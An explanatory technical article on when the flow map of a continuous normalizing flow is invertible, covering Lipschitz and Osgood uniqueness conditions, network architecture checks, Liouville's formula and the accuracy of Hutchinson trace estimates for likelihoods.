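# When the flow map of a continuous normalizing flow stops being invertible

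## Continuous normalizing flows and what invertibility means for them

A continuous normalizing flow (CNF) is a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as images, sounds or arrangements of the atoms in a molecule. It starts from a point of random noise, usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and moves it to where a data point might be. A neural network sets the direction and speed of the motion. An image with d pixel values is treated as one point in d-dimensional space, and the noise is a point in the same space. We can therefore ask whether the motion is invertible, meaning that each finished image leads back to exactly one noise point. Computing the probability density of an image under the model, or recovering the noise it came from, relies on this property.

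Continuous normalizing flows are named after normalizing flows, an older family of models that stack a finite number of invertible layers. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents the continuous version as the limit in which the number of layers grows to infinity and each layer's step shrinks to zero.

### Velocity field, trajectory and flow map

The network computes a velocity field v(x, t), which gives the speed and direction of a point at position x and time t. Time runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (data). Each point obeys the ordinary differential equation

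dx/dt = v(x, t),

which fixes the rate of change of the position at every moment, and leaves the position itself for someone to work out by solving the equation. The path of one point, drawn in space and time together, is its trajectory. The flow map φₜ sends each starting point x₀ to where its trajectory stands at time t, so φ₁ is the map from noise to data.

Suppose points on a line move with velocity v(x, t) = (ln 2)x ≈ 0.693x. Nonzero points move away from zero, and they go faster the farther out they are. The solution is x(t) = 2ᵗx₀, so at time 1 every point has doubled its distance from zero, and φ₁(x) = 2x. If the velocity then changes sign, each point returns to where it began after one more unit of time.

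A CNF can be inverted by solving its differential equation backward in time. This works as long as only one trajectory passes through each point at each time, which requires a condition on v. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) introduced the model in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* and pointed out that the function v need not be one-to-one itself, because with unique solutions "the entire transformation is automatically bijective", meaning one-to-one and onto.

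### One-to-one maps, homeomorphisms and diffeomorphisms

A map is one-to-one if it sends different points to different points. On the real line, x² is not one-to-one because it sends both −3 and 3 to 9. A map is onto if every point of the target is the image of some point. As a map from the real line to itself, eˣ is one-to-one but not onto, because it is never negative, so it has no inverse.

A one-to-one map can still tear the line. For example, a map that fixes the negative numbers and shifts all the others one unit to the right sends no two points to the same place, but it leaves a gap. A homeomorphism cannot tear the line, because it is one-to-one, onto and continuous in both directions. The map x³ is a homeomorphism, but its slope at zero is zero, so its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent there. This means x³ is not a diffeomorphism, which must be one-to-one, onto and continuously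 differentiable in both directions. The maps 2x and x³ + x are both diffeomorphisms.

The last distinction matters for likelihoods because their formula contains a derivative of the inverse. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) includes in its definition of a flow the stronger requirement that the flow map be a diffeomorphism at every time.

With more than one dimension, the Jacobian matrix takes the place of the slope. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output coordinate changes when the j-th input coordinate moves. The determinant of this matrix is a single number, the factor by which the map scales small volumes, with a minus sign if the map flips orientation as a mirror does. Some maps of the plane:

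- (x, y) → (2x, 2y) has determinant 4, because areas quadruple.
- (x, y) → (2x, y/2) has determinant 1, although it turns squares into long thin rectangles.
- (x, y) → (−x, y) is a mirror image and has determinant −1.
- (x, y) → (x, 0) flattens the plane onto a line. Its determinant is 0, and nobody can recover y.

### Why the determinant enters the density

A probability density is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Spread a total probability of 1 evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the density there is 1. Apply the doubling map. The same probability now covers the interval from 0 to 2, so the density has dropped to 1/2. Nothing else happens in the general case. If φ₁ is a diffeomorphism, J(x) is its Jacobian matrix at x, and y = φ₁(x), then

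p₁(y) = p₀(x) / |det J(x)|,

where p₀ is the density of the noise and p₁ that of the model's output. This is the change-of-variables formula. In d dimensions the doubling map divides the density by 2 to the power d. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 coordinates, so people work with logarithms:

log p₁(y) = log p₀(x) − log |det J(x)|.

Doubling every coordinate of such a picture lowers the log-density by about 2,129.

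Contraction raises the density around each moving point. The textbook chapter *From Discrete Transformations to Continuous Flows* (Fuge, 2025) uses the field v(x, y) = (−x, −y), which pulls the whole plane toward the origin. After time t, every distance has been multiplied by e⁻ᵗ and every area by e⁻²ᵗ, so the log-density at each moving point has risen by 2t. Fuge moved 2,000 points this way up to t = 1.5, and the computed log-densities differed from the exact ones by about 0.000004 on average.

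The change-of-variables formula assumes that each y comes from exactly one x. Under the map x², both 3 and −3 contribute to the density at 9. Using only x = 3 leaves out one of these contributions but still gives a plausible number, so the error is easy to miss. Invertibility therefore matters in practice even when a model's samples look fine, because the densities it computes can still be wrong.

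The determinant also takes a lot of computation, on the order of d³ arithmetic operations for a general matrix, as Onken, Wu Fung and colleagues (2020) point out in *OT-Flow*. Older normalizing flows therefore restrict their layers to forms whose determinant is easy to compute. CNFs avoid this restriction by adding up the divergence of v along the trajectory.

### From likelihood training to flow matching

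Chen and colleagues trained their CNFs by maximum likelihood, adjusting the network to make the density of the training examples as high as possible. To compute the density of one example, they solved the equation backward from the data point to its noise point, evaluated the Gaussian density there, and corrected for the change of volume along the way. Solving backward takes about as much computation as solving forward, which is an advantage over the older flows. In *FFJORD*, Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues (2018) extended the method to images by replacing the exact divergence with a random estimate that takes less computation. Their model reached 3.40 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 (lower is better) with less than 2 percent of the parameters of Glow, a leading flow of the older kind, which reached 3.35.

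Training was slow because every step required a full numerical solution of the equation, and the number of network evaluations per solution tended to grow as training went on. Training the image models took about five days on six GPUs.

Flow matching, which several groups proposed in 2022, takes the solver out of training. *AnyPhoto* (2026), a paper on image generation, lists Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX among the systems built on it. In the simplest version, each training step draws a noise point x₀, a data point x₁ and a random time t, and joins the two points by a straight conditional path:

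xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁.

A point on this path moves with the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network receives xₜ and t, and the loss is the squared error of its output, averaged over all draws:

E ‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

Paths from many different pairs run through the same place at the same time, each with its own velocity, while the network has one output per place and time. Squared error settles the conflict by averaging. Suppose that, of the pairs whose path passes through x at time t, three quarters move right at speed 2 and one quarter moves left at speed 2. The loss is then smallest if v(x, t) = 1. In general the minimizer is the marginal velocity

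u(x, t) = E[x₁ − x₀ | xₜ = x],

the conditional average of the path velocities, given that the path is at x at time t.

This works because the average squared distance between v and x₁ − x₀ equals the average squared distance between v and u, plus the scatter of x₁ − x₀ around u, which does not depend on the network. Training on individual pairs therefore pushes the network's parameters in the same direction as training on u would, without anyone having to compute u. Lipman and colleagues prove this for a wider class of losses. They also prove that, under smoothness conditions, the flow of u has the same distribution at each time before t = 1 as the straight paths do, and so carries noise toward data. However, a trajectory of this flow generally does not follow any of the straight paths, and x₀ need not end at the x₁ it was paired with in training.

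Likelihood training runs the flow backward on every example, but flow matching never does, so a low flow matching loss doesn't test whether the flow can be inverted accurately.

### Uses that need an inverse

Generating images does not require an inverse, because the user only draws noise, solves the equation forward and keeps the result. It would not matter if two noise points gave the same picture. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator, pass noise through an unrestricted network and provide no formula for the likelihood, as Grathwohl and colleagues note.

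Encoding a data point back to noise requires a computable inverse, and so does evaluating the data point's likelihood. Solving the ODE backward once gives both the noise point and the log-density.

Molecular simulation is the most demanding case. At a fixed temperature, a molecule takes up the arrangement x with a probability proportional to exp(−U(x)), where U is its energy in suitable units. This is the Boltzmann distribution, and drawing independent samples from it directly is hard. A Boltzmann generator draws arrangements from a flow that imitates the distribution, and then corrects the imitation by giving each arrangement the importance weight

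w(x) = exp(−U(x)) / p₁(x).

Weighted averages over the samples approach the true values as the number of samples grows. The weights also give differences in free energy between two systems, as *Boltzmann generators for amorphous particle systems* (2025) explains. *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (OuYang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) names free energies as a main reason scientists want model likelihoods.

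Here the computer can obtain p₁(x) during the forward solution, without ever running the flow backward. Rehman, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, note accordingly that an inverse only has to exist; its explicit form is unnecessary. But exist it must. Suppose that in some region two noise points land on each arrangement and contribute equally to its density. The change-of-variables formula counts one of them, p₁ comes out at half its true value, and every weight in that region is twice too large. The weighted average then converges to a wrong number, and further samples do not help. (Had the same error occurred everywhere, dividing by the sum of the weights would have cancelled it.)

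### Three maps with one name

Papers use "the flow" for three different objects, and much confusion about invertibility comes from carrying a result from one to another.

The ideal flow is the exact flow of the marginal velocity u. For a finite set of training examples, u has a closed formula, so mathematicians can study this flow without training a model. Pierret, Hurault and colleagues (2026) state in *Tessellations of Semi-Discrete Flow Matching* that when Gaussian noise is paired independently with the data, the flow map is a bi-Lipschitz diffeomorphism at every time before t = 1. Bi-Lipschitz means that neither the map nor its inverse stretches distances by more than some finite factor. At t = 1 the map is not invertible, because whole regions of noise collapse onto single training examples.

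That map can only return the training set, so people generate images with a trained network instead, and the network's exact flow is a different map. In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between the two velocity fields. They trained a network with 34 million parameters on between 10 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared its output with the formula for u. The match was close with 10 images but worsened with more, especially around t = 0.15 and near t = 1. From about 3,000 images on, the generated pictures moved clearly away from their nearest training examples. The network produces new images because it does not match u exactly. So neither the collapse at t = 1 nor the proof of invertibility before t = 1 carries over to the trained network. A claim about the network's exact flow has to be argued from its weights and activation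 functions. The remark by Chen and colleagues about unique solutions applies to the network's flow.

The computed map is the one a numerical solver evaluates, and it only approximates the exact flow because the solver takes finite steps. The simplest solver, Euler's method, replaces x by x + h v(x, t), where h is the step size. Fuge's field, v(x, t) = −x, pulls every point toward the origin. Its exact flow over one unit of time divides all distances by e ≈ 2.718, which can be undone by multiplying by e. A single Euler step with h = 1 sends every point x to x − x = 0, so the starting point cannot be recovered. Fuge used 200 steps of a more accurate method, fourth-order Runge–Kutta, on the same field. The resulting map is invertible, and its outputs were within about 0.0000001 of the exact positions.

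The difference also shows up in trained models. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers built on the same kind of differential equation, one with steps of 1/256 and another with steps of 1/8. The computed trajectories stayed apart with the small steps but crossed with the large ones. The large-step model's accuracy fell sharply when it was tested with a more precise solver, because the network had adapted to the coarse solver's errors. Unlike these classifiers, a flow matching network is not trained through a solver, so it has no solver errors to adapt to. Coarse steps at sampling time can still merge points, as the Euler step above does.

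A guarantee is therefore useful only if we know which map it covers. The closed formula for u supports statements about the ideal flow. Unique trajectories and a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the trained velocity field concern the network's exact flow. A round-trip test, which encodes a point, decodes it and measures the distance to the original, concerns the map computed with one particular solver and step size. None of these guarantees automatically applies to a few-step map, which is a network that approximates the flow by jumping along its trajectories without a solver.

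## Check that only one trajectory passes through each point

A network's exact flow is invertible if its trajectories are unique and each one lasts from time 0 to time 1. Both properties usually follow from the network's formula, so one can check them before drawing samples.

### The Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem

The standard condition limits how much the velocity can differ between nearby places. At each time t there must be a number L(t) such that

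|v(x, t) − v(y, t)| ≤ L(t) |x − y|

for all points x and y. The smallest such number is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity field at time t. For a differentiable field on a line, it is the steepest slope. If L(t) has a finite integral over the interval, and the speed at the origin does too, then exactly one trajectory starts from each point, and it lasts for the whole interval. This is the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem, which many textbooks name after Picard and Lindelöf. In the version that Rudolph (2026), in *Transport by rough vector fields*, gives, the velocity may jump from one moment to the next but not from one place to the next.

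The same condition controls distances. Let r(t) be the distance between two trajectories. It cannot change faster than their velocities differ, so its rate of change lies between −L(t)r and L(t)r, and the logarithm of r rises or falls at a rate of at most L(t). Adding up these rates gives Grönwall's inequality in both directions:

exp(−∫₀ᵗ L ds) |x₀ − y₀| ≤ |φₜ(x₀) − φₜ(y₀)| ≤ exp(∫₀ᵗ L ds) |x₀ − y₀|.

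For two trajectories to meet, log r would have to fall to minus infinity, but it can fall by at most the integral of L, so the flow map is one-to-one. The field (ln 2)x reaches the upper bound, since L = ln 2 and all distances double in one unit of time. With L = 10, two noise points a distance 1 apart could end up as far as 22,000 apart or as close as 0.00005.

Running time backward gives the inverse. The field −v(x, 1 − s), where s is time measured back from the end, has the same Lipschitz constants as v, so the theorem applies to it as well. Exactly one backward trajectory therefore leaves any point y, and it ends at a starting point whose forward trajectory leads to y. This starting point is unique because the flow map is one-to-one. By Grönwall's inequality, neither the map nor its inverse stretches distances by more than a factor of exp(∫L dt), so the flow map is a bi-Lipschitz homeomorphism.

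*Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) concludes from this argument that a flow preserves the topology of its input space, so it cannot tear a region apart or glue two regions together. On a line, it cannot swap two points, because one would have to pass through the other. In two or more dimensions, points can go around each other. Liu, Lü and Zuazua (2026) prove in *Autonomous Flows* that a single time-independent field can then carry any finite set of distinct points to any distinct targets, using one layer of ReLU units (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero).

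### A field that merges points

Let a point on a line move toward zero at a speed equal to the square root of its distance from zero:

dx/dt = −sign(x) √|x|.

This field is continuous, but its slope has size 1/(2√|x|), which grows without limit near zero, so no Lipschitz constant exists. For a positive start, √x falls at the constant rate 1/2. The point reaches zero at time 2√x₀ and stays there. By time 1, every start with |x₀| ≤ 1/4 has arrived. For starts above 1/4 the map is

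φ₁(x₀) = (√x₀ − 1/2)²,

with a mirror image on the negative side. An interval of length 1/2 has become a single point.

Outside this interval, the derivative of the map is 1 − 1/(2√|x₀|). It is 0.5 at x₀ = 1, about 0.09 at x₀ = 0.3 and about 0.02 at x₀ = 0.26, and falls to zero at the edge, x₀ = 1/4. If the noise is a standard Gaussian, the map sends about 20 percent of it to exactly zero, so the output distribution has no density there.

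The flow looks fine forward in time because each starting point has only one trajectory. Backward from zero, a trajectory can stay there for any length of time and then move to either side, so every starting point between −1/4 and 1/4 is a possible origin. A solver that runs backward from zero computes a velocity of zero, so it stays there and returns zero as the origin, without warning that infinitely many others are possible.

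The textbook example of non-uniqueness uses the same square root. In *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026) solve dx/dt = √|x| from x = 0 and find two solutions. The point can stay at zero forever or leave along x(t) = t²/4.

### A field that loses points

The field dx/dt = x² has a finite slope, 2x, at every point, but no single number bounds all these slopes. On any bounded interval it is Lipschitz, and that is enough to keep trajectories from meeting. The solution is

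x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t),

which reaches infinity at time 1/x₀ if x₀ is positive. A start at 2 escapes at time 1/2 and a start at 1 escapes at time 1, so no start at 1 or above has a position at time 1. The remaining starts follow φ₁(x₀) = x₀/(1 − x₀), which approaches −1 for very negative x₀ and grows without limit as x₀ approaches 1. They fill only the values above −1.

This map is smooth and one-to-one where it exists, and its derivative, 1/(1 − x₀)², is never zero. Yet about 16 percent of standard Gaussian noise never reaches the output, so the output density integrates to 0.84 instead of 1. A data point at −2 has no corresponding noise point, because its backward trajectory goes to minus infinity after half a unit of time.

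The Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem excludes this case by requiring a single Lipschitz constant for the whole space. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) uses this condition for a network with Lipschitz activations. It constructs the solution over a short interval, then starts again from the endpoint. The permitted length of each interval depends only on the Lipschitz constant, so the intervals never shrink and can cover any length of time. For x², the slope increases as the point moves away from zero, so the permitted intervals get shorter and together cover only a finite time.

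A limit on speed also prevents escape. Suppose that |v(x, t)| ≤ B(1 + |x|), which means that the speed grows at most linearly with distance from the origin. Then

|x(t)| ≤ (1 + |x₀|) eᴮᵗ − 1,

as Mena, Kuchibhotla and Wasserman (2025), in *Statistical Properties of Rectified Flow*, show. The same limit holds backward in time. A field with at most linear growth that is Lipschitz on every bounded region, with a constant that does not depend on time, therefore has a flow map that is a homeomorphism of the whole space.

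Such a map need not have a uniform bound on distortion. For example, the flow map of v(x) = sin(x²) is a diffeomorphism but not bi-Lipschitz. The field never exceeds speed 1, but its slopes grow with x. Near its resting points at √(2π) ≈ 2.5 and √(4π) ≈ 3.5, one unit of time stretches small distances by factors of about 150 and 1,200, and farther out the factors grow without limit.

### Weaker conditions

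Some fields have no Lipschitz constant even on a bounded region, and yet their trajectories are unique. Let ω(r) bound the difference in velocity between two points a distance r apart, with ω(0) = 0. Two trajectories at distance r then separate no faster than ω(r), so to get from distance 0 to distance 1 they need at least the time

∫₀¹ dr/ω(r).

If this integral is infinite, trajectories that start at the same point never separate. This is Osgood's criterion, from 1898. The Lipschitz case, ω(r) = Lr, satisfies it, and so does r log(1/r) for small r. The square root, ω(r) = √r, does not, because its integral is 2.

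Osgood's criterion applies equally forward and backward in time, so together with linear growth it makes the flow map a homeomorphism. However, it gives a weaker bound on errors than a Lipschitz condition does. If ω(r) = r log(1/r), a small distance r₀ can grow in time t to r₀ raised to the power e⁻ᵗ. After one unit of time, an initial difference of one millionth can become 0.006, whereas under a Lipschitz constant of 1 it stays below 0.000003.

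The criterion can't be relaxed by much. In *Sharpness of the Osgood Criterion for the Continuity Equation*, Colombo and Kumar (2026) take any ω that fails it and, in any dimension from two up, construct a velocity field with modulus of continuity ω that has at least two trajectories from every starting point in a set of positive volume. Their field also has zero divergence, so uniqueness can fail this widely even when the flow preserves volume. Earlier constructions had reached only ω(r) = r(log r)², which left a gap between that and r log(1/r). Colombo and Kumar closed the gap with fields that move matter at many nested length scales at once.

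Nagumo's criterion guarantees uniqueness even if the Lipschitz constant grows like c/t near time 0, as long as c is below 1, although the integral of c/t is infinite. This is useful because, as Mena and colleagues show, flow matching's target velocity can lack a uniform Lipschitz constant even for very smooth densities.

**One-sided bounds.** Another relaxation limits only how fast points move apart:

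(v(x, t) − v(y, t)) · (x − y) ≤ C |x − y|².

The left side is half the rate at which the squared distance grows, so distances grow by at most a factor of eᶜᵗ and forward trajectories are unique. Trajectories can still merge, as they do under the collapsing field −sign(x)√|x|, which satisfies the condition with C = 0 because its points never move apart.

Lions and Seeger (2023), in *Transport equations and flows with one-sided Lipschitz velocity fields*, study what remains of the inverse in such cases. They write the inequality with the opposite sign, so their uniqueness result applies backward in time. For example, the velocity v(x) = −sign(x) moves every starting point within distance t of zero to zero by time t. They prove that almost every point y in the target still has exactly one origin. Mapping such a y back to its origin and then forward returns y, but mapping a noise point forward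 and then back may not return the same noise point. A round-trip test that starts from data can therefore pass even though the flow has merged a region of noise.

**Flows for almost every starting point.** In 1989 Ronald DiPerna and Pierre-Louis Lions dropped the requirement that every starting point have a unique trajectory. Rudolph presents their theory with detailed proofs. It covers fields whose derivatives exist only in an averaged sense, provided that the divergence is bounded and the field does not grow too fast. Luigi Ambrosio later extended it to certain fields with jumps. The theory yields a regular Lagrangian flow, which satisfies the differential equation from almost every starting point and compresses no volume by more than a fixed factor. Any two such flows agree at almost every starting point.

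This is weaker than a homeomorphism. Suppose all points of the plane to the right of the vertical axis move up at speed 1, and all points to the left move down at the same speed. The divergence is zero on both sides, and Ambrosio's theory selects a flow that preserves areas, so the computed densities are correct. But the flow tears the plane along the axis, so two nearly identical images can have noise points far apart. The theory does not cover the collapsing field, because that field's divergence, −1/(2√|x|), has no lower bound.

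Randomness can make trajectories unique even when the velocity field is rough. Colombo, Hess-Childs and Rowan (2026), in *Effective Lagrangian regularity and the uniqueness threshold for random Hölder velocity fields*, consider fields that are sums of independent random components, one for each length scale. Velocities at points a distance r apart differ by roughly r to the power α, with α below 1, so Osgood's criterion fails. If α exceeds 1/2, trajectories are still unique with probability 1 as long as they stay away from places where the velocity is zero. The large-scale motion carries each point across many small-scale components, whose effects largely cancel. For α below 1/2, there are examples in four or more dimensions where trajectories are non-unique from a set of starting points with positive volume. These results don't guarantee uniqueness for a trained network, because its components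 are not independent random draws.

### What the parts of a network contribute

Dense and convolutional layers alternate linear maps with an activation function that acts on each coordinate. The activations ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and ELU never increase distances, so only the linear maps can. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) recall in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the Lipschitz constant L is therefore at most the product of the linear maps' largest stretch factors. Every such network with finite weights thus meets the conditions of the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem, if time enters as one more input.

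The bound proves that an inverse exists, but it's often too large to show how accurately we can compute it. Four layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 3 give L ≤ 81, and e⁸¹ is about 10³⁵. The true constant may be far smaller, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. Some training methods keep the constant low.

Whether the flow map is differentiable also depends on the activation. A smooth activation such as tanh makes the velocity field continuously differentiable, so the flow map and its inverse are too, and the map is a diffeomorphism. ReLU has a kink at zero, which can carry over to the flow map. For example, when v(x) = max(x, 0) on a line, negative points stay put while positive points move away from zero. After one unit of time, the map has slope 1 to the left of zero and slope e ≈ 2.718 to the right, so it is bi-Lipschitz and easy to invert but has no derivative at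 zero. *ANODE* (2019) notes this limit for Lipschitz fields in general.

The kinks do little harm to likelihoods. A Lipschitz map is differentiable at almost every point, and that is enough for the change-of-variables formula if the map is also bi-Lipschitz. *Generalization of the Change of Variables Formula with Applications to Residual Flows* (2021) similarly handles invertible ReLU layers by allowing exceptions on a set of volume zero.

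Attention layers are harder to check. A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of all the tokens. In the usual dot-product version, with one-dimensional tokens, the weight of token j in token i's average is proportional to exp(a xᵢxⱼ), where a is a learned number. Kim and colleagues prove that this layer has no global Lipschitz constant. If token i is at zero, the derivative of its output with respect to its own position is a times the variance of the tokens, plus 1/N for N tokens. With a = 1 and three tokens at 0, s and −s, this derivative is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

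Dot-product attention outputs an average of tokens, which is never longer than the longest token, so it grows at most linearly. It is also smooth. Dense layers with smooth activations have the same two properties, and combining such layers preserves them. The resulting velocity field has a flow for all times, and its flow map is a diffeomorphism, but as with sin(x²), there is no uniform bound on the distortion.

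*A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (Castin, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where attention is the entire velocity field. For tokens within a radius R, the speed is at most proportional to R and the slope to R². Trajectories exist for all times and are unique, and the radius grows at most exponentially. The paper's bound on how far two solutions can drift apart is exponential in that radius, so it quickly becomes too loose to use. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that on a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant of attention grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens.

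Many transformers avoid the problem of distant tokens with a normalisation layer before each attention layer. It subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by √(variance + ε). If ε is positive, the output stays within a bounded region, where dot-product attention is Lipschitz, so the two layers together have a global Lipschitz constant. This constant can be very large. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the normalisation alone contributes a factor of about 1,000 where the variance almost vanishes. Kim and colleagues change the attention layer instead. They compute the weights from squared distances rather than dot products and use the same matrix for both tokens in each comparison, which makes the layer Lipschitz on the whole space.

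Linear attention, a variant that takes less compute because it leaves out the exponential and the averaging, can send trajectories to infinity in finite time. Its output grows with the cube of the token size. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional tokens all at x and weights equal to 1, the equation is dx/dt = x³, and a trajectory starting at a nonzero x₀ reaches infinity at time 1/(2x₀²). *SympFormer* (2026) connects such blow-up, for a version of linear attention with momentum, to very large tokens in networks with a finite number of layers.

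### Checklist for an architecture

This check requires the complete formula for v(x, t), including any rescaling outside the network. Dropout must be off, because it would change the field from one evaluation to the next.

1. Look for jumps in x. Rounding, hard thresholds and routing that sends each token to its few best-scoring subnetworks all cause them. A jump rules out both the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem and Osgood's criterion. ReLU and max-pooling cause only kinks.
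2. Look for infinite slopes. They come from roots of quantities that can reach zero. Division by a norm or a standard deviation needs a positive ε in the denominator, or the velocity can jump where that quantity vanishes.
3. Check growth at large x. Layers that multiply two functions of the input, such as linear attention and many gated layers, can grow faster than linearly. They are safe behind a normalisation layer with positive ε.
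4. Check the whole time interval. A factor 1/(1 − t), which appears when a network predicts the clean image and a formula converts this into a velocity, has an infinite integral up to t = 1. The theorem then covers only times up to some point before 1.
5. Check the activations. If steps 1 to 4 raise no problem, smooth activations give a diffeomorphism. ReLU gives a homeomorphism that may lack derivatives at some points, and it is bi-Lipschitz if the field has a global Lipschitz constant.
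6. If the application needs accurate encodings, estimate L on the region that the trajectories visit and compute exp(∫L dt). A factor of 100 means that an error of 0.001 in the data point can become at most 0.1 in the noise point.

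## Compute the Jacobian determinant and know what it shows

If a velocity field passes the checklist and uses smooth activations, its flow map is a diffeomorphism. To compute likelihoods with this map, we also need the determinant of its Jacobian matrix. For a flow, we can find this determinant without building the matrix.

### Liouville's formula

Take two trajectories that start very close together, at x₀ and x₀ + δ. To first order in δ, their separation at time t is J(t)δ, where J(t) is the Jacobian matrix of the flow map φₜ at x₀. Let A(t) be the Jacobian matrix of the velocity field at the point the trajectory has reached. The velocities of the two points then differ by A(t)J(t)δ, and this difference is the rate at which the separation changes. Since this holds for every small δ,

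dJ/dt = A(t) J(t), with J(0) = I.

The identity matrix I appears because no point has moved at time 0. The equation is linear in J even if the velocity field is nonlinear in x.

Over a short time h, J becomes approximately (I + hA)J. Determinants multiply, so det J picks up the factor det(I + hA). In two dimensions, if A has the rows (a, b) and (c, e),

det(I + hA) = (1 + ha)(1 + he) − h²bc = 1 + h(a + e) + h²(ae − bc).

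For small h only the term h(a + e) matters. It contains the trace of A, the sum of the diagonal entries. The same happens in any dimension, because every product in the determinant other than that of the diagonal contains at least two off-diagonal entries and hence a factor of h². The trace of A is the divergence of v, so

d(det J)/dt = (div v) det J, and det J(t) = exp(∫₀ᵗ div v ds),

with the divergence taken along the trajectory. This is Liouville's formula. Ehrhardt, Gottschalk and Riedlinger (2025), in *Numerical and Statistical Analysis of NeuralODE with Runge-Kutta Time Integration*, state it for continuously differentiable fields that have a global Lipschitz constant at each time. Together with the change-of-variables formula it gives

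log p₁(y) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ div v dt,

which Chen and colleagues call the instantaneous change of variables.

We can check the determinant formula on the field x², whose flow map at time 1 has the known derivative 1/(1 − x₀)². A point that starts at 1/2 reaches 1 at time 1. Along the way, the divergence 2x rises from 1 to 2, and its integral over time is 2 ln 2. The exponential of that integral is 4, which equals 1/(1 − 1/2)².

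### Why the determinant stays positive

The determinant starts at 1 and equals the exponential of the integral of the divergence along the trajectory, so it can reach zero only if that integral goes to minus infinity. This cannot happen if the field is Lipschitz with constant L, because each diagonal entry of A is at most L in size, which keeps the divergence between −dL and dL. The field −sign(x)√|x|, which collapses an interval, is not Lipschitz at zero. Along its trajectory from 1/4, the divergence is −1/(1 − t), and the integral goes to minus infinity as the point reaches zero.

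For an exact smooth flow, then, the regularity that the earlier checks established makes the map invertible and its determinant positive, so finding a positive determinant adds no evidence. The number a program prints is even less informative, because the exponential of any finite sum is positive. Under v(x) = −x, for example, the formula returns e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 for the single Euler step that sends every point to zero, although the true determinant of that step is 0.

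### Exact trace or random estimate

In one pass, automatic differentiation can multiply A by any vector we choose, which takes about as much computation as one network evaluation. It doesn't give the diagonal of A directly, so the exact trace takes d passes, one per coordinate. *StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues, 2026) computed likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images with a random estimate of the trace, and the solver called the network about 980 times per solution. With the exact trace, each call would need 3,072 passes, or about three million per solution.

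The random estimate is Hutchinson's estimator, which *FFJORD* introduced to CNFs. It draws a vector ε, called a probe, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes εᵀAε. The expected value is the trace of A, because εᵢεⱼ averages 0 for different coordinates and εᵢ² averages 1. One probe takes one pass, which reduces the computation by a factor of about d (*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, 2019).

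Let A have the rows (1, 3) and (1, 2), and let each coordinate of ε be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

εᵀAε = 3 + 4ε₁ε₂,

which is either 7 or −1. The average is 3, the correct trace, but every single estimate is off by 4. In general the variance of one such probe is

Σ (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)², summed over all pairs i < j,

which is the formula in *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) written out entry by entry. The diagonal contributes no noise, and neither does a pure rotation, for which aⱼᵢ = −aᵢⱼ. Gaussian probes add noise from the diagonal as well. For the field v(x) = −x on CIFAR-10 images, a probe of ones and minus ones gives exactly −3,072, while a Gaussian probe has a standard deviation of 78. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) therefore does not recommend Gaussian probes when the trace is all one wants, and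 it treats the method as a way to get a few correct digits.

Averaging over m probes divides the variance by m, so halving the error takes four times as many probes. *Dynamic Trace Estimation* (2021) reports that no known method improves on this rate for general matrices. *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses Hutch++, which looks for the directions that A stretches most, computes their share of the trace exactly and estimates only the rest with random probes. The bound on its variance falls like 1/m² instead of 1/m, but the proof requires a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. The Jacobian matrix of a velocity field rarely meets this condition, because any contraction produces eigenvalues with a negative real part.

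*Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) warns that a general matrix can also have a trace near zero but large off-diagonal entries, in which case the noise in the trace estimate may be far larger than the trace itself.

Jagwani and colleagues compared the estimators with the exact trace on a 26-dimensional diffusion model of measurement uncertainties in galaxy brightness. Diffusion is closely related to flow matching, and this model generates data through the same kind of differential equation.

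| Method | Standard deviation of the error in log-likelihood | Speed relative to the exact trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson, 1 probe | 6.12 | 2.3 |
| Hutchinson, 2 probes | 4.37 | 1.9 |
| Hutchinson, 4 probes | 3.08 | 1.4 |
| Hutchinson, 8 probes | 2.14 | 0.9 |
| Hutch++, 4 probes | 2.98 | 0.1 |
| StAD, a learned estimate | 3.41 | 2.1 |

An error of 6.12 in the log-likelihood means the density is off by a factor of about 450. With eight probes, the estimator was slower than the exact trace and still typically off by a factor of 8. StAD trains a second network to predict the divergence. Its predictions contain no random noise, but they were systematically off, with an average error of 0.46 that repeated runs cannot remove.

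The noise can be just as troublesome in higher dimensions. In a 100-dimensional problem in *Conditional neural control variates for variance reduction in Bayesian inverse problems* (2026), the estimate had a relative error of 66 percent with one probe and still 8 percent with 100. The exact diagonal was quick to compute for that network, so using 100 probes took about 106 times as long as computing the exact answer.

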